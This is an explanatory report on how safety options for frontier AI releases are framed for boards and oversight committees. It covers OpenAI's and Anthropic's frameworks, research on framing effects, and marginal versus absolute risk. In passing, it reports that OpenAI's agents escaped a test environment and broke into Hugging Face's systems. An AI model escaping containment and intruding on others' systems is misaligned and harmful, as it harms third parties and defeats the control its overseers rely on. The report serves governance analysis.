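# How Safety Options Are Framed and Presented to Boards and Oversight Committees

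## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and what is put before them?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available when it is built. Before releasing one, the large developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Executives and directors then decide whether the results allow a release. They do not run the tests themselves but work from reports, whose writers have already chosen which results to include, how to describe them and what courses of action to propose.

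Formal procedures for release decisions are new. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four headings, including risk governance. OpenAI's procedure is useful to examine in detail because regulators, a court case and journalists have added to what the company has published.

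### One decision, from test results to regulator

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out the main steps. In August 2026 the company said it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and some of its practice has since moved beyond the 2025 text.

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat. Adequate safeguards must be in place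 before a High model is released and while a Critical model is being developed. OpenAI's own rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what those safeguards are.

The process begins with automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous ability. OpenAI sets in advance the score that will count as a warning. Testers use a version of the model that seldom refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, the company treats the result as a lower bound. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then unreleased. It based this conclusion on a few days of tests and on expert assessments. The phrase "cannot rule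 out" puts the burden of proof on whoever believes that the model is below the threshold.

Test results then go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect their interpretation. For a model over a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each route to harm, how well those safeguards work, the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards) and any notable limitations of the information. Version 2 does not name the author of either report. In the earlier beta framework, OpenAI had assigned its Preparedness team to gather the evidence and write regular reports with recommendations. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded that team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team still exists. Outsiders therefore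 cannot say with confidence who now writes the reports, on which all later steps depend.

The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. On the Capabilities Report, SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by human experts to defeat the safeguards, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. On the Safeguards Report, it can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose more safeguards or other conditions of release. It may, but need not, seek an independent expert opinion. SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models,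 so it partly judges marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists.

Cancelling a model is not among the listed findings, and SAG commits to recommending further actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That rule is reasonable, because a narrow fix that works is better than a broad one. But this design also lets milder options reach executives more easily than severe ones.

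The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. He can act without SAG, which OpenAI specifies has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can see the process, review decisions and require information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to the public. It also described new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be" reviewed with SAG and overseen by the SSC, which leaves open how many are.

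Disclosure to regulators follows a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May of that year to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, staff record why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. The threshold for severe harm is much lower here and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. After an incident, OpenAI first analyses whether the law requires it to report, then gathers the information for the authorities. Regulators, like the board, therefore receive information that starts from a judgement made inside the company.

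The two documents also differ in legal weight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that a breach of the *Frontier Governance Framework* exposes the company to penalties under the California act, but the promise to stop development at a Critical threshold appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*. The group takes a side in the dispute, but it bases this point on comparing two public texts.

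### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC was weaker at first. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 as a committee that would make recommendations to the full board. It was led by four directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive). Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness and security. Management was therefore well represented on the committee meant to examine its safety decisions.

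Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that the committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations of new models and to delay a launch until the company had addressed the committee's concerns.

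The committee's present standing comes from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions, which they set down in a memorandum of understanding and a statement of no objection. By the account of Not For Private Gain, the terms that matter most for release decisions are these:

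- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, with a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release.
- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board and can observe all meetings of the company's board.
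- The company must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, a second director must also sit on the Foundation's board alone.

Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. They did, however, turn an arrangement the board had made for itself into a commitment to two state authorities.

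How far the power reaches is unclear, because OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or its own reading of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain found no public sign, as of September 2026, that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. If the Foundation has no such staff, the SSC depends heavily on the papers that management sends it, whatever its formal powers.

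The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Since he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, his appointment appears to supply the second director the agreements call for. It also gives the committee another member who can read a technical report critically, though it does not give the committee a staff.

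### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers use similar documents but assign the decision to different people. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, since revised, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the safeguards were sufficient. They then had to report the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and its main power is to elect directors, so its influence on any one release is indirect.

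Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company and has no separate board of this kind. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left approval to internal governance bodies, naming several safety and compliance councils as examples. Models over a threshold could go to general release only after such a body judged the safety case adequate. Neither text gave a committee outside management the explicit power to halt a particular release, which the SSC has on paper.

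### The options

A release decision usually involves more choices than yes or no. The choices put to the decision-makers, called the option set, typically come from the following courses of action or some mixture of them.

| Option | Can the company reverse it? | Who bears the main cost? | Does it need an active decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release: general access | Partly. It can withdraw access, but not harm already done or copies of published model weights | The public, if safeguards fail | Yes |
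| Limited or staged release: selected users first | More easily, while the group is small | Excluded customers and the company; the public to a lesser degree | Yes, at each widening |
| Release with added safeguards: filters, monitoring, identity checks | Much as for full release, though it can tighten the safeguards | The company pays for them, users meet more refusals, the public carries the residual risk | Yes |
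| Further testing: release waits for an answer to a stated question | Yes | The company, in time and staff | Yes, to commission the tests |
| Delay: release waits for a date or condition | Yes, except for the lost time | The company and would-be users | Often not. It lasts as long as nobody approves |
| Pause of training: work on the model itself stops | Yes, at the price of a restart | The company and its researchers | Yes, unless a rule triggers it |
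| Cancellation: the company gives up the release or the model | Sometimes, if it keeps the weights | The company and those who would have benefited | Yes, though an endless delay has the same effect |

The burdens of caution tend to fall on the company, and soon. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported significant costs and delays to research from the new security standards, and an estimated 20% increase in the computing needed to run the models under expanded monitoring. A board paper can give figures and dates for effects like these. The harm from a bad release is harder to compare with them because it is uncertain and falls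 mostly on outsiders. Delay can also harm outsiders, since the same cyber ability that helps an attacker can help a defender.

The same decision can also be labelled in different ways. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, it presented the decision as a delay, saying it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If the company had called this a cancellation, it would have had to defend giving up a product rather than postponing one, although users would have noticed no difference that day.

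Whether an option needs an active decision depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if a body rejects a proposal or does nothing. At OpenAI the default differs between the chief executive and the SSC. If the chief executive does not approve, there is no release. If he approves and the SSC stays silent, the release goes ahead under the 2025 framework, which lets the SSC review and reverse decisions but does not require its prior consent. If the 2025 agreements give the SSC a true right of approval, its silence would instead block the release. Outsiders cannot tell which rule holds without seeing the contract. The company has written a clearer default for monitoring models during training and testing, under which staff need a reason to continue after a serious alert. According to Help Net Security, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary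 should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Five things a presenter can do

Suppose testers tried 1,000 times to get a new model to give forbidden help with a cyberattack, and succeeded 20 times. A manager then writes the paper for the board.

The manager can frame the result by writing either that the safeguards stopped 98% of attempts or that 20 attacks got through, both of which are true. The manager can choose the options by offering only release next week or a six-month delay, leaving out a trial with vetted customers. The manager can also choose the evidence, for instance by basing the paper on this automated test rather than on a slower study by outside experts. The manager can withhold information, such as an attack method that a colleague found last week and that works nearly every time. Or the manager can misstate the result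 by writing that no attempt succeeded.

Only the misstatement is plainly false; every sentence in the other four versions of the paper could be accurate, yet the board might decide differently after reading each one. Framing, choosing options and choosing evidence are unavoidable, because every paper needs wording, a list of options and a selection of results. An honest writer in a hurry can bias all three without noticing. Withholding is different because the presenter knows of something that could change the decision and leaves it out. In practice, withholding can be hard to distinguish from choosing evidence, and the difference depends largely on whether the reader asked for the missing item or had a right to expect it.

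OpenAI's framework guards against some of these better than others. It requires the Safeguards Report to include a section on notable limitations, which is a direct check on withholding, but it has no matching section for options that staff considered and dropped.

A current lawsuit alleges two of the five, though about statements to the public and to a regulator rather than to a board. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, concerns an incident that July in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The state alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. It also alleges that the company refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested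 these claims. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

Outsiders can rarely establish even this much about papers that go to a board, because companies almost never publish board papers or minutes. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. His testimony in a lawsuit the following May revealed that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary, and its employees can ask for a summary of SAG's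 recommendation, but neither is the paper that the directors read. Most of what is known about such papers comes from litigation, leaks and official inquiries, so it disproportionately concerns decisions that ended in a dispute or an accident.

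## Does the way an option is described change which one people choose?

Framing means describing the same facts and consequences in different words, or comparing them with something different. Researchers measure its effect by giving two groups the same choice, worded differently for each, and comparing their answers. The answers usually differ, but by less than in the most famous experiment. Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical questions about health and money, so applying it to the directors of an AI company requires some care.

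### Lives saved and lives lost

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 university students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people in the United States. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose Programme A.

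Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, this time described by how many people would die. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programme C has the same outcome as Programme A, but only 22% chose it. All four descriptions imply 400 deaths on average, so a difference in expected deaths cannot explain the reversal.

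Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further unit counts for less, so the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so 200 lives saved are a sure gain that people prefer to keep. The word "die" sets it at no deaths, so 400 deaths are a sure loss that people gamble to avoid. In symbols, a prospect with a chance p of outcome x and a chance q of outcome y has the value π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y), where v is the value of a gain or loss and π is the weight a person gives to a probability.

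These weights differ from the probabilities. People give too much weight to small chances, and the theory implies that they will value cutting a risk from 1% to zero more than cutting it from 2% to 1%. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described in two ways a vaccine that lowered the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as working fully against one of two equally likely virus strains. OpenAI's Safeguards Report, which pairs each route to harm with a safeguard, could produce a similar effect. A claim to have closed one route completely may sound better than a claim to have halved the total risk, even when both describe the same reduction.

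The reference point can also change while the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a racegoer who has already lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. The theory predicts that more people will take the bet if they measure it from the start of the day, as a chance to get back to even, than if they measure it from the present, as an ordinary gamble. By the same reasoning, managers who regard an announced launch date as already theirs would see a delay as a sure loss and accept more risk to avoid it. This is a prediction from the theory, not an observation of any board.

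Presenting decisions separately can also change what people choose. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people were given two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and offered the combinations to 86 other people, all 86 rejected that pair, because the opposite pair left them $10 better off whatever happened. A committee that reviews each release separately could likewise approve a series of risks that it would reject if it considered them together.

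The way an option is described can also affect experts' choices. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some respondents saw the chances of living and others the chances of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chances of living.

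Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes a study in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and recovery, and others read that 10 of 100 die. In both versions, nobody died during radiation, but surgery offered a better chance of being alive after five years. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those given the survival figures and 44% of those given the mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients.

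Naming the treatments also made people in the cancer study more likely to choose surgery, as did giving life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving to particular dates. Life expectancy is a different statistic, not a rewording, so the study bears on the choice of evidence as well as on framing in the strict sense.

### How large is the effect?

Later studies found smaller effects than the original. *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Kühberger, 1998) combined 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average difference between wordings of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is small to moderate by the usual conventions. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original.

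If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of 0.6 means that roughly 63% choose the safe option under one wording and 37% under the other. An effect of 0.3 means roughly 57% and 43%. Shifts of this size would seldom overturn a clear majority in a board vote, but they could change the result of a close one.

Unlike most experimental subjects, directors have relevant experience, decide as a group and face real consequences, but none of these reliably protects them from framing effects. Kühberger found that the effects differed little between students and people from the population that the problem concerned, or between individuals and groups. Tversky and Kahneman saw a similar pattern in a version of the two-choice problem with real payoffs. However, directors can ask for the other half of a statistic and usually know something about the person who wrote the paper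 in front of them, while subjects in such experiments answer short questions with fixed information.

### Does "200" mean exactly 200?

Some researchers doubt that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" may mean at least 200, since the sentence leaves open what happens to the other 400. "400 people will die" may likewise mean at least 400. On that reading, Programme A is better than the gamble it is paired with, and Programme C is worse than its own paired gamble, Programme D, so it is sensible to pick A in one version and D in the other.

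Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that the framing effect vanished when he made it explicit that the numbers were exact, and returned when he wrote "at least". He also found that most people read the standard wording as a minimum. However, Simmons and Nelson (2013) reported on their blog Data Colada that the effect persisted when the word "exactly" was added. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, also still found the effect after removing the ambiguity.

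The two sides disagree about why people change their answers and whether it is irrational to do so. Neither denies that the ordinary wording shifts choices, and boards receive the ordinary wording. If Mandel is right, the problem is in one respect easier to fix, because the writer can state whether a figure is exact, a minimum or a maximum. A director who reads one of OpenAI's capability results as a best estimate, when the testers mean it as a lower bound, will think the model less dangerous than the testers do.

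Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a listener can reasonably take a speaker's wording as a hint about what the speaker knows. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Similarly, a director who hears "only 20 attacks got through" learns that the manager considers 20 a low number. That is useful if the manager is a fair judge, but misleading if the manager mainly wants the release to go ahead.

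### The existing course and the middle option

Describing an option as the status quo can also make people more likely to choose it. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave nearly 500 students a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. One question asked how they would invest an inheritance from a great-uncle, with a choice of a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was in cash, and others that much of it was already in one of the four investments. An option was more popular when it was the existing one, and this advantage grew with the number of alternatives. The researchers found similar behaviour in data on university staff's real choices of health plans and retirement funds.

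In a release decision, either waiting or launching can often be described as the status quo. Waiting fits because the model is still unreleased and users would see no change. But if the company has set a date and reserved computing capacity, launching is the existing course and waiting departs from it. A manager who writes "proceed as planned" is treating the launch as the status quo. The effect of that wording is separate from the bargaining power that comes with the default outcome.

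Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied consumer products that differed on two qualities, such as price and performance. A product gained market share when the other options listed made it the middle one. He also studied the attraction effect, in which people choose a product more often when a similar but clearly worse one is also listed. This effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. Directors have to justify their choices, sometimes in court, so accountability may make them more sensitive to the other items on a list.

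Changing the list of options can easily change which one is in the middle. If a board paper lists release with safeguards, a trial with selected customers, and a six-month delay, the trial is the compromise. If the paper replaces the trial with publishing the model's weights, which would let anyone run and modify it, release with safeguards becomes the middle option, although nothing about the model has changed.

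None of these experiments involved the release of an AI model or used sitting company directors, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one that did. A researcher could design one fairly simply by writing two accurate papers that present the same facts about a past release in different words, then giving each participating technology company director one of them at random. Until someone runs such a test, the physicians are probably the closest comparison, because they were experts judging a serious risk in their own field.

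### A worked example: release now or wait eight weeks

Suppose a company can release a model now or wait eight weeks. The figures here are invented. Releasing now carries a 2% chance of an incident costing $20 billion. Waiting costs $150 million, and the extra work on safeguards cuts the chance to 1%. A manager could accurately describe this choice to the board in four ways.

| Description | Option it favours | What the board does not learn from it |
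|---|---|---|
| "The model is 98% safe now and would be 99% safe after the delay" | Release, because the two figures look almost the same | The size of the incident, the cost of waiting, and that the risk falls by half |
| "The delay halves the risk" | Delay | The starting risk, the size of the incident and the cost of waiting |
| "Eight weeks for one percentage point" | Release | The size of the incident, the cost of the eight weeks, and that one point is half the risk |
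| "We save $200 million in expected losses for $150 million spent" | Delay, by a small margin | That the real outcome is either no loss or a $20 billion loss, who would bear it, and how uncertain the 1% is |

In *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions*, Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed experiments in medicine that compared relative figures, such as "halves the risk", with absolute ones, such as "from 2% to 1%". People judged the same reduction to be larger (by about 0.4 standard deviations) and more persuasive (by almost 0.7) when it was presented in relative terms, but they did not understand it any better.

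The expected-cost description is the most complete of the four. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance. Releasing now has an expected cost of $400 million, which is 2% of $20 billion. Delaying has an expected cost of $350 million, which is 1% of $20 billion ($200 million) plus the $150 million spent, so it is better by $50 million. That margin depends heavily on the 1%, which is a forecast of the chance of the loss after eight weeks of work.

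| Chance of an incident after the delay | Expected loss avoided | Result after paying $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $300 million | Delay is better by $150 million |
| 1% | $200 million | Delay is better by $50 million |
| 1.25% | $150 million | Equal |
| 1.5% | $100 million | Release is better by $50 million |

So the answer changes if the estimate is off by more than a quarter of a percentage point, and nobody can measure the chance of a rare incident that precisely. A company would need to observe about 2,300 comparable releases of each kind to tell 2% from 1% by counting incidents, with a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 1% is therefore a judgement, and a manager could honestly put 1.5% in the paper if they favour release or 1% if they favour delay.

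The starting risk matters too. If the delay would halve any starting risk, waiting is worth the money only when today's risk is above 1.5%. A board told only that the delay "halves the risk" can't tell whether that risk is 4%, which clearly justifies waiting, or 0.1%, which doesn't.

The choice also depends on whose losses the board counts. If the company would bear $5 billion of the damage and outsiders the other $15 billion, waiting costs the company $150 million and saves it an average of $50 million. A board that counted only the company's losses would release, but it would wait if it also counted outsiders' losses. OpenAI's directors, who must set stockholders' interests aside on safety questions, would have reason to count the full $20 billion.

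A more useful paper would give the board both risks with their ranges, the size of the loss and who bears it, and the break-even point of 1.25%. The directors could then focus on the deciding question of whether the delay will cut the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points.

Companies' public policies have rarely called for numbers like these. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. None stated what residual risk the company would accept or included a process for estimating probabilities. They believe that artificial superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and they expect honest numbers to count against the companies. Their argument for publishing estimates does not depend on that belief. They accept that an estimate may be a guess,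 but argue that outsiders can criticise a stated guess and the company can update it.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The example so far has used absolute risk, meaning all the harm that might follow from the release. A company can instead count only marginal risk, the harm that the release adds beyond what would happen without it. Changing the comparison in this way can affect the decision more than any choice of words.

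In the invented example, releasing the model would add less risk if a rival had already released a similar one with weaker safeguards. If the company estimates that three-quarters of the attackers who would use its model for a cyberattack would otherwise use the rival's, the release adds only half a percentage point of risk, and the delay would halve that to a quarter of a point. A quarter of a point of $20 billion is $50 million, well below the $150 million cost of waiting. The board should now release, even though neither the model nor its test results have changed.

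The argument for marginal risk is that it measures what the decision changes. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects few people and deprives everyone else of its benefits, including help with defence. Withholding it may also do harm if customers move to a less careful rival.

The argument works only for harms where one model can stand in for another, such as an attack by someone looking for any capable model. It does not apply to an accident in which a company loses control of its own system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the existence of other companies' models did not reduce the harm the intrusion added. A paper that discounts every kind of risk because other models exist will understate some of them.

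Marginal risks can also build up. Each company treats the others' models as part of the background, so each new release adds to the background for the next. Ten releases that add half a point each bring the total to about five points, although nobody approved a five-point risk. The calculation also depends on how well a rival's safeguards work, which outsiders often don't know. The manager has to estimate the discount, and a larger discount favours release.

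Judging options by absolute risk avoids the build-up, because existing danger does not excuse adding more. It is also closer to what the public cares about, which is whether the harm happens at all. Its drawback is that one company controls only part of the total risk. A company that holds to an absolute limit while its rivals do not may give up sales and influence for a small gain in safety. How small the gain is depends on whether rivals would fill the gap the company leaves, and the two sides often disagree about that.

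### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI wrote a marginal comparison into version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not use comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
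- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

"Adjust" here means "lower", because the clause concerns a rival with weaker safeguards and its last condition sets a floor just above the rival's level. OpenAI used the same verb in its April 2025 announcement, writing that "we may adjust our requirements". "We may lower our requirements" would have described the same policy and would probably have drawn more attention. The clause still drew objections, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks (Fortune, 2025).

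The clause usefully puts the burden of proof on whoever wants weaker safeguards, and the public notice gives outsiders a chance to object. An explicit rule is also better than a quiet exception in the middle of a launch. However, the minimum level of safeguards depends on the least careful competitor. If two companies had the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards towards the level of a third company that had none, and still truthfully claim to be more protective than that company. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

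OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also weigh the baseline risk from rivals' models in its ordinary reviews, where the three conditions do not apply. If the group gave that baseline a lot of weight, it could accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause or announcing a change.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework, and it is unclear whether it will keep the competitor clause, which is one of the newer parts. Most of the framework dates from December 2023, and OpenAI told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the framework no longer fits the systems the company now builds.

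### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic moved further from absolute risk in 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Under earlier wording, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic would have to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The commitment did not depend on rivals' behaviour. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call Version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

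Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, as needed to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

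"Highly capable" here refers only to a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that automated research has probably caused. A model that was dangerous in other ways, such as by helping to make biological weapons, might not trigger either promise to delay. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic instead commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections.

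The change also moved the burden of proof. Under the old policy, a company had to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new one, the duty to delay begins only once there is good evidence about competitors, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. In those cases, it has made no promise to delay. OpenAI's normal requirements stay in place until the company confirms that a rival has been careless, so the stricter rule still applies when OpenAI is unsure what its rivals are doing.

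Anthropic bases its case for the change on a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI has made a similar argument for shared limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. A policy that admits these pressures may be more honest than a promise the company would break under them.

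Critics answer that the promise was valuable because keeping it would require sacrifice. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Defenders reply that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Critics respond that Anthropic could have written the promise as conditional from the start. The argument about rivals is also awkward because every company in the race can make it, including the one in front.

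The new policy includes some protection against misleading uses of marginal risk. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's share of the total is small. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. That explanation must also cover the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

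The marginal argument also changes who decides. Normally management approves the Risk Report before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal analysis plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This rule is sensible because it sends the argument most open to self-serving estimates to people outside management. Its weak point is the word "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so a member of management probably decides whether the rule applies.

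Anthropic still delayed its models after dropping the commitment. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks appropriate. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the delays as costly and the six-week training delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk. A company can evidently hold back while its competitors continue, which weakens the claim that companies can hold back only if everyone does. But the pause, announced eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, was at the company's own discretion, and the company can end it at its own discretion too.

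## How much can the person who sets the agenda determine the outcome?

An agenda-setter decides which matters and options reach a decision-making body, and in what order. This can determine the outcome even when every description is fair and every director understands the descriptions. How much influence the agenda-setter has depends mostly on how the directors disagree and whether they can propose their own options.

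### Three directors, three options

Suppose Alice, Ben and Carmen must choose between releasing a model to everyone, releasing it to selected customers, and delaying it. Alice wants access to be as wide as possible. Ben prefers the limited release, but would rather delay than release to everyone. Carmen prefers to delay, and likes the limited release least because she thinks attackers could steal the model while most defenders went without it.

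| Director | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Release | Limited release | Delay |
| Ben | Limited release | Delay | Release |
| Carmen | Delay | Release | Limited release |

Alice and Carmen prefer release to limited release. Alice and Ben prefer limited release to delay. Ben and Carmen prefer delay to release. Whatever the board picks, two of the three directors would prefer another option, which political scientists call a voting cycle. If the board votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the order of the votes decides the result.

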